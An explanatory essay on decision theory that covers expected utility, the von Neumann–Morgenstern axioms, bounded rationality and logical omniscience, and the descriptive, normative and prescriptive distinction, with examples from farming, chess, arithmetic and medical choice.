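# Descriptive, Normative and Prescriptive Standards for Agents with Limited Computation and Information

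## Ideal choice and the limits of real agents

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose among options when they are uncertain how each would turn out. An agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all work on the subject, and their theories make three kinds of claims. Descriptive claims are about how agents actually choose. Normative claims are about the standard for evaluating a choice. Prescriptive claims are about how an agent with given limits should go about choosing, or how others could help it choose.

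Since the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant standard of rational choice has been to choose the option with the highest expected utility. This standard is simple and exact, and strong arguments support it, but no human or computer can fully meet it. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the alternative project of describing rational choice in a way that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether this project can provide a true standard of good choice for limited agents, or just useful advice for agents who fall short of the only true standard there is.

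### Credence, utility and expected utility

Expected utility theory describes an agent by two sets of numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1: someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. A utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option *a* and possible states of the world *s*,

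EU(a) = Σ p(s)·u(a,s)

where p(s) is the agent's credence in the state and u(a,s) is the utility of taking the option in that state.

Take a farmer who can harvest a field today or leave it one more day to ripen. Rain tomorrow would ruin a standing crop. Suppose the farmer's credence in rain is 0.3, and the utilities are these:

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 6 | 7 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7 |
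| Wait a day | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

Waiting is slightly better. The two options tie when the credence in rain is one third, and the farmer should harvest today if it is higher. If the farmer waits and it rains, the choice was unlucky but still right given what the farmer believed and wanted.

### The axioms behind the numbers

Few people could say what their utility for a ripe crop is, so the theory needs to explain where utilities come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an explanation in 1944. They started from preferences between prospects, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and showed that utilities can be derived from preferences that meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states these conditions as three axioms.

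Ordering has two parts. First, the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Second, the comparisons are transitive, so an agent who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.

Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. This axiom also makes it possible to measure utility. For example, we can assign the farmer's best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. If the farmer is indifferent between an early harvest in dry weather and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the early harvest has a utility of 7.

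Under independence, if an agent prefers P to Q, mixing each with the same chance of the same third option does not reverse that preference. For example, a farmer who prefers a ripe crop to an early one should also prefer a coin toss between a ripe crop and a ruined field to one between an early crop and a ruined field.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all three axioms, then there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved representation theorems that derive both the agent's credences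 and its utilities from its preferences.

The axioms themselves have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the requirement that an agent be able to compare all options as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and several rival theories drop independence because people's attitudes to risk often violate it. These critics want a different ideal, but the problem of agents' limits would remain even if everyone accepted the axioms.

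The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. Habit, instinct or a rule of thumb will do if it leads to the right act. The theorem does not require anyone to multiply credences by utilities, so it is no objection to the theory that people rarely do. A serious objection has to show that no process would let a real agent reliably make its choices fit the pattern, and the best place to look for one is in what the theory requires of belief.

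### Coherence and logical omniscience

An agent is coherent when its credences obey the axioms of probability and its preferences obey the axioms of utility theory. The probability axioms require that no credence is negative, that every logical truth has credence 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. This can cost them money, because they would think 60 pence a fair price both for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. If they bought both, they would spend £1.20 and collect exactly £1.

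These modest-looking rules have a drastic consequence. Suppose that A entails B, so that B is true whenever A is. Then B can be true in two ways that exclude each other: along with A, or without A. By the addition rule,

p(B) = p(A) + p(B and not A)

and since the last term cannot be negative, p(B) is at least as large as p(A). A coherent agent therefore has at least as much credence in any consequence of a belief as in the belief itself, and nothing in the derivation depends on whether the agent has noticed that the one follows from the other. Philosophers call the resulting condition logical omniscience: certainty of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what one is certain of.

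*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a homely example. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. It follows from elementary arithmetic of which you are already sure, so coherence requires you to be sure of it too, and to say it and take the money. Anyone can pronounce the words. Hardly anyone would know in time that those are the words to pronounce. (Savage himself worried that his theory would make a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π compute it first, even at a cost greater than the prize.)

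Logical omniscience also explains how an ideal agent could always choose the best act without calculating. If the agent's evidence and values determine which act is best, the agent is already certain of it. Real agents can often find out what follows from their beliefs only by calculating, which takes memory and time.

### The kinds of limit

A bounded agent is one whose information, memory, time or computing power is limited, which is to say every agent that anyone has met.

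In the ideal theory, an agent learns by conditionalization. When it receives a piece of evidence, it adopts the credences it previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true. Evidence learned this way stays at credence 1 permanently, so an ideal agent remembers what it had for dinner on every day of its life. Human memory is much more limited. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, later work puts the figure perhaps as low as four.

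Long-term memory is far larger, but a belief stored there does little until something brings it to mind. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a man who looks into a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty and holds a lit match nearby for light. The man knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match has a flame, but he has filed one belief under ways of starting fires and the other under ways of seeing in the dark, and he never thinks of the two together. Careful experts can also fail to connect what they know. Cherniak notes that at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that no bacteria are growing in a clear spot. They did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that stops bacteria.

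Even a machine with perfect recall would have trouble storing all the credences and utilities it needs. Credences in two propositions do not in general determine the credence that both are true, so a complete set of credences over 50 logically independent propositions needs a number for each of the 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) combinations of true and false. The utilities require as many again. Programmers reduce the total by assuming that many of the propositions have no bearing on one another, which is harmless only where it is roughly true.

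What an agent can work out depends on both its time and its computing power. Most people could factor 82,717 with a pencil and an afternoon, and a pocket computer could do it within ten seconds. For other problems, the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of time or computing power would be enough.

The theory handles some missing information well, but it handles possibilities the agent never thinks of badly. The farmer does not know whether it will rain, and can represent that ignorance with a credence of 0.3 without departing from the ideal. But Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), pointed out that the classical picture requires a definite pay-off for every possible outcome and so has no room for "unanticipated consequences". He also distinguished the options an agent has from the usually smaller set the agent considers.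 For example, a shopper who comes home without soap had the option of buying it and would have preferred to, but didn't think of it.

### How large the gap is

All this might suggest that real agents are near misses, a little forgetful and a little slow. Two calculations suggest otherwise.

Simon's favourite example was chess. Chess has no chance moves or hidden information, so a player with unlimited computation would face no uncertainty. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. A procedure called minimax determines which of these is true. It starts from finished games and works backwards, marking each position with the best result the player to move can get if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for that player. Two ideal players would know the result before the first move, so one would resign or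 they would agree to a draw.

Exact minimax for chess would require examining more lines of play than there are molecules in the universe, according to a comparison by Simon reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Simon estimated that even sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. He then tried a cruder search, of the kind he thought players use, on two middle-game positions. He looked for a move that leads to a clearly won position and checked the opponent's replies to it, which required examining fewer than 100 variations. Chess programs can rule out most lines without following them and can look much further ahead than a person, but they are still far from being able to search the full tree from the opening position.

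Chess is designed to be hard, but even a requirement that looks as basic as not contradicting oneself can be infeasible to check by the textbook method. That method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic propositions and checks whether any combination makes all the beliefs true together. Each additional proposition doubles the number of lines. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines by now. The table for a set of beliefs built from 138 independent propositions has more than 3 × 10^41 lines.

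A truth table for 140 propositions, the round number often used in retellings of Cherniak's 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, has 2^140 lines, or about 1.4 × 10^42. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly describes this figure as the number of pairs of beliefs to check. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, which any laptop could check. But checking pairs can miss an inconsistency among three or more beliefs. Suppose someone believes "the key is in the coat or the car", "it is not in the coat" and "it is not in the car". Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not.

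Cherniak's number applies only to truth tables, which are a slow method. Modern programs can often determine whether a set with many thousands of basic propositions is consistent, because they find shortcuts in how the propositions are related. For the hardest sets, though, the time that every known method needs still grows exponentially, and nothing guarantees that a person's opinions form an easy set. Truth tables also handle only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Once beliefs contain "all" and "some", no algorithm can determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows, as Alonzo Church proved in 1936. Cherniak concluded that the perfect logician of the standard theory would have to outdo any computer, even one with unlimited time and memory. He was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point.

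More effort or better education could not close the gap. Still, chess players often criticize each other's moves, and they take the clock into account when they do. A player who spends an hour on the first move and then has to rush the next thirty has made a mistake that is hard to describe without mentioning that thinking takes time. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) say that playing well means using one's limited computing power as well as possible. Simon had earlier compared limits on computation with limits on speed. An animal's top running speed helps determine which actions are open to it, and he saw no reason why the limits of its thinking should not likewise help determine what counts as a rational choice for it.

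A defender of the ideal can accept all of that and still say that the best move in a chess position is best whether or not anyone can find it, and that the rest is advice about how to use one's thinking time. If no real agent can choose as the ideal theory says, is there a correct standard for that agent short of the ideal?

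## Descriptive, normative and prescriptive claims about decisions

Whether limited agents have their own standard depends partly on how standards differ from advice. Writers on decision-making have long sorted claims into descriptive and normative ones, and since the 1980s many have added prescriptive claims as a third kind. They do not all draw the lines in the same places, and they disagree about what "normative" means.

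### From two terms to three

Decision theory's distinction between descriptive and normative claims is a version of the older contrast between "is" and "ought". Around 1740 David Hume complained that moral philosophers move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) still presents the distinction between descriptive and normative claims as the standard division. A survey could refute the claim that most people would rather have £100 for certain than an even chance of £250, but not the claim that they ought to take the gamble, because people do not always do what they ought.

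The psychologist Jonathan Baron (1994) recounts in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that economists at first treated expected utility theory as both an ideal and a prediction, because they had done well by assuming that people are roughly rational. Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 described choices that violate the theory and concluded that it was wrong on both counts. The proposal that it could be right as an ideal and wrong as a prediction came only in 1979, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

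Their clearest support came from pairs of answers that contradict each other. Most people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. In a second problem, there is a 75 per cent chance of winning nothing and a 25 per cent chance of getting to choose between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $45. Most people pick the $30 when asked to choose in advance. But 80 per cent of 25 per cent is 20 per cent, so this is the original choice in two stages, and people readily see this when someone points it out. A theory that predicts both answers may be excellent psychology, but it can hardly be a theory of how to choose well.

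Once people's actual choices were seen to differ from the ideal, there was room for a third kind of work, helping people whose choices fall short. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, says that several writers drew the three-way distinction independently in the 1980s: Freeling in a 1984 paper on decision aiding, Baron in a 1985 book, and David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky in 1988. Baron finds parts of it already implicit in John Stuart Mill and Herbert Simon.

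Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, added "prescriptive" to "descriptive" and "normative" because much of what they wanted to discuss fitted neither of those two terms. Descriptive analysis, as they define it, is about how and why people think and act as they do. Normative analysis is about how idealized, super-intelligent people should think and act, and it leaves out regret, short attention spans and the inability to do intricate calculations. Prescriptive analysis is about how a particular real person could choose better, and its advice has to suit that person's abilities and temperament. In a footnote they said that they were defining the terms this way for one chapter only and did not want to change common usage, in which many authors treated "normative" and "prescriptive" as synonyms.

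They also gave each kind of model its own test. A descriptive model is good if it fits observed choices, a normative model if it is an acceptable idealization of rational choice, and a prescriptive model if it helps people decide better. The same fact can therefore matter in three ways. Suppose gamble A offers at least as good a chance as gamble B of reaching each level of winnings, and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing B violates stochastic dominance. A normative theory that permits this violation is open to serious objection for that reason alone. A descriptive theory has to account for the violation if people commit it, and a prescriptive analyst looks for a way to prevent it.

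### One axiom in three roles

Bell and colleagues illustrate the distinction with transitivity, which is part of the ordering axiom.

Normative theorists adopt transitivity because it seems reasonable, and what they prove from it doesn't depend on whether anyone's preferences are actually transitive.

Bell and colleagues make the descriptive claim that most people occasionally violate transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. One of several explanations they suggest shows how sensible steps can lead to such a cycle. A person consults three experts, who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst. If the person follows the majority on each pair, they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The same can happen without experts if the person weighs three considerations that rank the options in these three ways.

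We know less about how often people have truly intransitive preferences than Bell and colleagues suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality, later researchers argued that many of the experiments compared preferences people held at different times. The axiom applies to preferences held at a single time, so someone who changes their mind, preferring tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, does not violate it. This dispute is about the descriptive claim, and its outcome does not affect the axiom's standing as a norm.

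To illustrate the prescriptive use, Bell and colleagues imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot decide between A and C because they differ in too many ways. Suppose job A pays £60,000 with a forty-minute commute, and job C pays £50,000 with a five-minute commute. An adviser invents a job B that pays £56,000 with a forty-minute commute. Johnson is sure he prefers A to B, since the commute is the same and the pay is higher. On reflection, he is also sure he prefers B to C, since the extra £6,000 would more than make up for the longer commute. If he accepts that his preferences should be transitive, he now has a reason to choose A.

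This procedure doesn't describe what Johnson would have done by himself, and no axiom required the adviser to invent B. The adviser used a normative principle as a tool, which can mislead. Bell and colleagues recommend reversing the procedure by looking for an option D that Johnson ranks below C and above A. If the adviser finds one, Johnson's firm preference for A came from the choice of intermediate option.

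A medical example of theirs shows more of what prescriptive work involves. Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. For every 100 patients, the outcomes were these:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 |
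| Survives treatment, dies within the first year | 20 | 21 |
| Dies between the first and fifth year | 32 | 53 |
| Lives at least five years | 38 | 26 |

When McNeil and colleagues gave the figures as numbers of deaths, 61 per cent of people chose B, compared with 37 per cent when the same figures were given as numbers of survivors. Most people who learned that they had been inconsistent wanted to change one of their answers but could not tell which. The usual normative theory is of little use to them here, because it rules out the inconsistency but does not determine which answer to keep.

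Bell and colleagues suggest a way to help a patient choose between treatments A and B. The patient imagines an urn of 100 balls, each marked with one outcome for each treatment, and picks a treatment before drawing a ball. The balls can be marked so that 78 have the same outcome for both treatments, and those give no reason to prefer either. On the remaining 22, A brings death during treatment on 10 and at least five years of life on 12, while B brings death within the first year on 1 and death between the first and fifth year on 21. The choice becomes much simpler if A is made slightly worse, with 11 balls for each of its outcomes, and B slightly better, with death between the first and fifth year on all 22. The patient then decides whether to give up a certain one to five years of life for an even chance of dying during treatment or living at least five years. Because the changes favour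 B, a patient who would still take that chance should choose A in the original problem.

Each step relies on a normative principle. Removing the 78 balls, for instance, relies on the independence axiom, by which parts that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. But the patient might ask whether, after drawing a ball, she will learn what the other treatment would have brought. If so, she might regret her choice, so it could matter to her which outcomes share a ball, and the simplification discards that information. A normative theorist can rule that such regret should not count, but an adviser has to decide what to do about it, and Bell and colleagues admit that this is hard.

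### Arithmetic

Choices are controversial, so the three kinds of claim are easier to see in arithmetic, where nobody disputes the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example. The normative standard for whole numbers is the Peano axioms. They start from zero and the step from each number to the next, and they define addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (the number after b) = the number after (a + b). The principle of mathematical induction adds that if something is true of zero, and whenever it is true of one number it is also true of the next, then it is true of every whole number. Together, these rules settle that 27 + 15 = 42.

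Suppose that a child adds 27 and 15 and writes 312. A descriptive theory explains the mistake: the child added each column separately, got 3 and 12, and wrote them side by side. A prescriptive theory is a teaching method. It might have the child exchange ten single blocks for one long one until carrying makes sense. It would probably take another form for an adult, though the normative theory, the axioms of addition, is the same for both. Nobody would teach addition from the axioms themselves, because a pupil would have to apply the rule a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 fifteen times to get from 27 to 42.

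The three theories are distinct but depend on one another. The axioms determine what the teaching method should teach, and the psychology determines how. Even the description relies on the standard, because calling what the child did "addition" assumes that the child was trying to add and not, say, to copy digits in a pattern. Changing the standard also changes the teaching. A course on the arithmetic of infinite numbers would have to undo the lesson that adding something always gives more, because adding one to an infinite number leaves it the same size.

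The example does not test what to say when someone can never get the right answer, because nearly everyone can learn to do short sums. A child who answers 312 can learn to get 42. Within that limit, the example seems to favour the view that only an ideal standard is a real one, since 312 is as wrong for a seven-year-old as for a professor, and no one proposes a separate, more lenient arithmetic in which it is right. The encyclopedia also cautions that while it is fairly clear what numbers are, theorists disagree even about what an expected utility maximizer is supposed to be doing. It treats whether axioms can capture the standards for rational behaviour at all as an open question.

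### Why keep them apart

Baron assigns norms to philosophy, description to psychology and prescription to engineering. In his account, normative models are meant to serve as standards for evaluating judgments, so they need a justification that does not come from observing how people judge. Descriptive models explain why people depart from these standards, and Baron calls a departure a bias if it is systematic rather than random. Prescriptive models are designs for improvement, which can involve much more than advice. For example, many people stick with whatever option they get by default, so an employer can make a diversified portfolio the default pension plan, and its staff will invest more wisely without learning anything about investment.

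Baron has two arguments for keeping normative models separate from descriptive and prescriptive ones. The first concerns descriptive models. If researchers assume that people are rational and derive the standard of rationality from what people do, they will conclude that people meet the standard whatever they observe, and they will never find anything to improve. Baron thinks economics was arguably in this position until it began to take the psychology of decisions seriously.

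The argument rules out deriving a norm from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is rational, but it leaves room for facts to influence norms in other ways. A standard for runners might reflect the fact that no human can run a mile in one minute, and most runners could still count as slow under it. Bounded standards depend on what agents can do, not on what they actually do, so agents can still fall short of them.

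His other argument, about norms and prescriptions, is that following the norm as a procedure can lead to lower expected utility, because calculating takes time and time has value. The farmer could harvest today, with an expected utility of 6.7, or wait a day, with 7.0. If working out the odds and values takes half the morning and lowers the farmer's utility by 0.5, a farmer who calculates and then waits ends up with 6.5. A neighbour in the same position who follows the rule "when in doubt, get it in" harvests without calculating and ends up with 6.7, despite choosing the worse option. The neighbour did better as measured by expected utility, so the case counts against the norm as a method but not as a measure.

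Baron says that in many cases researchers should use the norm to evaluate choices, while the people making those choices should use something simpler. But he does not rule out thinking about the norm when deciding, since a short version of it can save time. Asking "which option has the best results overall, for everyone?" is often quicker than weighing several principles against each other.

Baron also warns against prescribing without a clear norm or a sound description. Psychologists once assumed that people are not creative enough because they do not think divergently enough, and built many training programmes on that assumption. According to Baron, the evidence indicated that a lack of divergent thinking was not a common problem.

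### Standards of rightness and decision procedures

Moral philosophers had made much the same point as Baron's argument about self-defeat in a dispute about act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences overall. Critics objected that nobody can use the theory, because the consequences of an act spread indefinitely and anyone who tried to add them up would never act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these objections confuse two things the theory might offer, an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for deciding what to do. If the theory offers only the first, the fact that it would make a bad procedure is no objection to it.

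The difference is easy to see for judgments. When psychologists ask people to estimate the population of a city, the normative model, as Baron says, is the right answer. Telling people to "be right" would not help them make an estimate, but the right answer is still the standard for judging their estimates.

Some utilitarians have built theories on this separation. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups the views of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton as "indirect utilitarianism". On such a view, a good person may decide by habit, affection or simple rules, but the consequences still determine which acts were right.

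Bales's distinction only partly matches the distinction between normative and prescriptive claims. An agent follows a decision procedure, but the pension default improves choices without anyone following one. The standard can also apply to both procedures and acts, and the two assessments may conflict, as they do for the farmer's neighbour, who used a good rule and did the wrong thing.

Defenders of the ideal can use Bales's reply to answer the complaint that people can't do the calculation. But the reply does not help with cases like the ten-second factoring problem, where the difficulty is what the standard demands, not how to meet it.

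### A path or a destination?

In *On the description of the prescription*, the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom (1996) in effect asked Baron how much prescriptions need to improve choices. A prescriptive model might be a set of rules for moving from what people do towards the norm, or it might be a goal that people can reach, in contrast to an ideal that they cannot.

On the path reading, a prescription gets all its authority from the norm. In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans (2011) distinguish evaluative from directive "oughts". "Poverty should not exist" is evaluative because it assesses a state of affairs. "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" is directive, and it holds only because of where the driver wants to go. In a reply to them, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes how such directives arise. When someone accepts a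 norm or a goal, and observation shows that a certain means is necessary or best for achieving it, that means becomes a derived norm. If all prescriptions are like this, they combine the ideal with facts about how to get nearer to it, without adding a new standard.

Baron's writing supports reading prescriptive accounts both as ways to improve decisions and as standards for judging them. He calls them "designs for improving decision making", which fits the first reading. But he also says that there is no use in calling something an error if no one can correct it, and that "the ultimate standards are prescriptive". These standards are the best rules to follow given people's limited ability to follow any rule, so someone who follows them has fully met the standard, which fits the second reading.

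The path and destination readings lead to different verdicts on a chess player who plays as well as anyone could with her memory and two hours on the clock, but misses a win that a computer finds. On the path reading, she still needs to improve, although she has no way to do so. On the destination reading, she has met the standard that applies to her, and the missed win is a fact about the position and not a fault in her play. Baron's scheme allows both verdicts, since he also keeps the norm as a theoretical measure for assessing individual decisions and the prescriptive rules themselves, but it is unclear which verdict is the criticism of the player. Beyth-Marom also objected that good prescriptions depend on a very specific norm, and that Baron's norm, which is to choose whatever best achieves people's goals, is too general to yield them.

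### Theories and their uses

We have so far called theories normative or descriptive for convenience. In *Norms and Descriptions*, the philosopher Niklas Vareman (2008) concludes that people can use theories of subjective expected utility normatively or descriptively, but that neither use makes the theory itself normative or descriptive. Starting from arguments by Isaac Levi and Hugh Mellor, he looked for a feature that would make such a theory one or the other and found no obvious one.

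Representation theorems are at the centre of decision theory, as the philosopher Lara Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*. Philosophers use them to say how people ought to choose, and also interpretively, to infer people's beliefs and desires from their actions. Psychologists use the same mathematics to predict choices.

Economists can use the ideal of perfect rationality in more than one way within a single argument, including as a reason to believe a prediction. Bell and colleagues note that many economists model agents as perfectly rational to get a first approximation to real markets. These economists know that most people do not reason that way, but they expect the few who do to profit from everyone else's mistakes until the market behaves roughly as the model predicts.

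A decision theorist assumes that a person can compare all options, and proves that the person has a utility function. A decision adviser, without making this assumption, starts with a few simple comparisons, asks the client to repair any inconsistencies, and gradually builds probabilities and utilities. Bell and colleagues call it a "Platonic myth" that these numbers were in the client's head all along. They favour the method but concede that they have no trial in which clients who used it fared better than a control group, which is the kind of evidence their own test for prescriptive models requires.

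A claim about what is optimal need not be normative. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, also replying to Elqayam and Evans, give the example of a salesman who must visit several towns. Given the map and the aim of travelling the shortest distance, which route is best is a matter of fact. A psychologist can use that fact to predict which route people will take, without any view about which they should take. The fact becomes part of a normative claim when someone uses the best route as the standard for judging the salesman.

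The psychologist Michael Waldmann argues in *Neurath's ship* (2011) that these uses can be separated at most partly, because a normative theory is itself an idealized description of a rational agent. In practice, both his view and Vareman's imply that labeling a theory descriptive, normative or prescriptive settles little. For example, Simon's idea is that people search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. A psychologist can offer this as a description of shoppers, an adviser can recommend it to a client for whom the full optimization is too complicated to set up, and a philosopher can propose it as the standard for judging whether the client searched well. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others.

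### Two meanings of "normative"

The three-way scheme is now common, but authors who use it disagree about what makes a claim normative. Some define the word by the kind of agent involved. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an online introduction, defines normative decision theory as the study of what a perfectly rational agent with infinite computing power would choose, and assigns the question of how limited agents can improve to prescriptive theory. Bell and colleagues take a similar approach when they refer to super-intelligent people.

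This definition affects which rules count as candidates. Under maximin, an old rule for choosing without probabilities, an agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The farmer would harvest today, because the worst result is then 6 rather than 0. The FAQ says that rules like this, which ignore some of the available information, could make sense for an agent with very little computing power. But it says there is no clear reason for an agent with infinite computing power to ignore information, and so no obvious place for these rules in a normative theory.

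The psychologist Raymond Nickerson (2011) takes the opposite view in *Norms, goals, and the study of thinking*, another reply to Elqayam and Evans. He holds that a normative theory specifies how we should think, "taking our capabilities and limitations into account". He knows that others call such a theory prescriptive and reserve "normative" for theories of how creatures without human limits should think, but he finds the distinction unhelpful. In his view, a rule that suits an unlimited creature is not a norm for us, even if others call it one.

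Elqayam and Evans use the terms in yet another way. They call the view that people ought to conform to a formal system, such as logic or probability theory, "prescriptive normativism", whereas Baron's scheme separates that ideal from prescription. They also treat bounded rationality as a matter of what is, not what ought to be, because the brain's limits come from biology. That is true of the limits, but it does not show that a standard should ignore them. The rules for fair boxing matches depend on the boxers' weight, which is also a biological fact.

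| | "Normative" | "Prescriptive" |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | How idealized, super-intelligent people should think and act | How real people can make better choices |
| Baron | A standard for evaluating judgments and choices | A design for improvement |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | The standard for evaluating a judgment or choice | What people ought to judge or choose |
| *Decision Theory FAQ* | What an agent with infinite computing power would choose | How limited agents can improve |
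| Nickerson | How we should think, given our abilities and limits | Not a separate category |
| Elqayam and Evans | Belonging to a formal system that serves as a standard | Holding that people ought to conform to such a system |

Some of these differences are harmless, because a reader can translate one vocabulary into another. The conflict between the FAQ and Nickerson is more serious. The FAQ's definition excludes any normative standard that makes allowance for limits, while Nickerson's excludes any normative standard for us that ignores them. Both settle by definition whether a normative standard should allow for limits, when that question needs an argument.

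Baron's 2012 definition avoids this because it classifies standards by their purpose. A claim is normative if it concerns the standard for evaluating judgments and choices, which leaves open whether that standard must suit an unlimited agent. An ideal standard ignores the agent's limits of memory, time and computation, while a bounded standard holds some of those limits fixed. Either could be the standard for evaluating what a limited agent does, but calling it normative is not enough to make it so.

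## What makes a standard normative

Chess has several kinds of standards. The rules determine which moves are legal. A chess computer can score each legal move by how much it helps or harms the player's position. A beginner who cannot calculate those scores can still follow advice such as "bring your knights out early". But a father who wants his six-year-old daughter to win has good reason to ignore the scores and the advice, and play a bad move.

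Writers on decision theory use "normative" for several kinds of standard: a measure for scoring choices, guidance an agent can follow, a rule that merely sorts choices into correct and incorrect, or a requirement that gives the agent a reason to comply. Few people doubt that someone could write down a rule that suits limited agents, or score agents by it. It is much less clear whether such a rule could give those agents a reason to comply, and whether the ideal standard does any better.

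### Formal and authoritative standards

Philosophers distinguish formal from authoritative normativity. A standard is formally normative if people can meet or violate it, as they can the rules of chess, a club's dress code or the grammar of Latin. A standard is authoritatively normative if people genuinely have reason to comply with it, regardless of which games they play or clubs they belong to. Morality is the usual candidate for an authoritative standard.

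Carter, in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, makes a similar distinction with the example of an assassin who hits a target from 100 feet. The shot may be excellent and a credit to the assassin's marksmanship, even though the assassin had no reason to take it. Likewise, a sharp knife is a good knife whatever anyone does with it. Carter thinks standards for belief work the same way. A correct belief about the number of grains of sand on a beach succeeds as a belief, even if it is not worth having.

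Carter also distinguishes three ways in which a basketball shot can be good. It can go in, perhaps by luck. It can be skilful, made in a way that usually works, even if it misses. Or it can go in because it was skilful. The farmer who waited a day and lost the crop to rain made a skilful choice that turned out badly. The standard of skill allows for some human limits, since nobody expects a player to control the ball's path to the millimetre, but most people who pick up a basketball still fall short of it. All three standards assess only the shot itself, not whether the player had reason to take it.

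Expected utility theory has the same gap. Małecka (2019) reports in *The normative decision theory in economics* that Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Leonard Savage all came to defend it as a normative theory because they thought its axioms were preconditions of rational behaviour. Samuelson did so before 1952, although he had fiercely criticised the theory as a description of behaviour. The idea that a theory can be right as an ideal but wrong as a prediction is therefore much older than 1979, the date in Baron's account. Małecka objects that a theory of what it means to be rational does not by itself prescribe anything. Getting from "this choice would be irrational" to "you ought not to make it" also requires the claim that people ought to be rational in that sense.

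### Assessing and guiding

If a standard gives people reasons, we might also expect it to guide them. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that decision theory has normative force only because of its role in deliberation. In his view, our beliefs and values ought to conform to its axioms because we use those beliefs and values to decide what to do.

In a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) replies that we also assess people on matters they cannot deliberate about. For example, we can fault the shopper who came home without soap for never thinking of it, even though comparing the options the shopper did think of would not have added soap to the list. Buchak sees two possible responses. The one she finds more plausible is to accept that a theory can be a standard of assessment without being useful as a guide. The other is to assess agents only on what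 they do with the facts available to them, and to treat forgetting an option as a fault other than irrationality.

If we accept that decision theory assesses choices without guiding them, it is in the position that Bales gave act utilitarianism. A standard that assesses agents only on the facts they have is more relative to the agent, and so closer to a bounded standard.

### Whether rationality gives reasons

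In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. It would be rational for him to mix the drink, since rationality depends on what he believes and wants. But he has a strong reason not to, and that reason depends on what is in the bottle.

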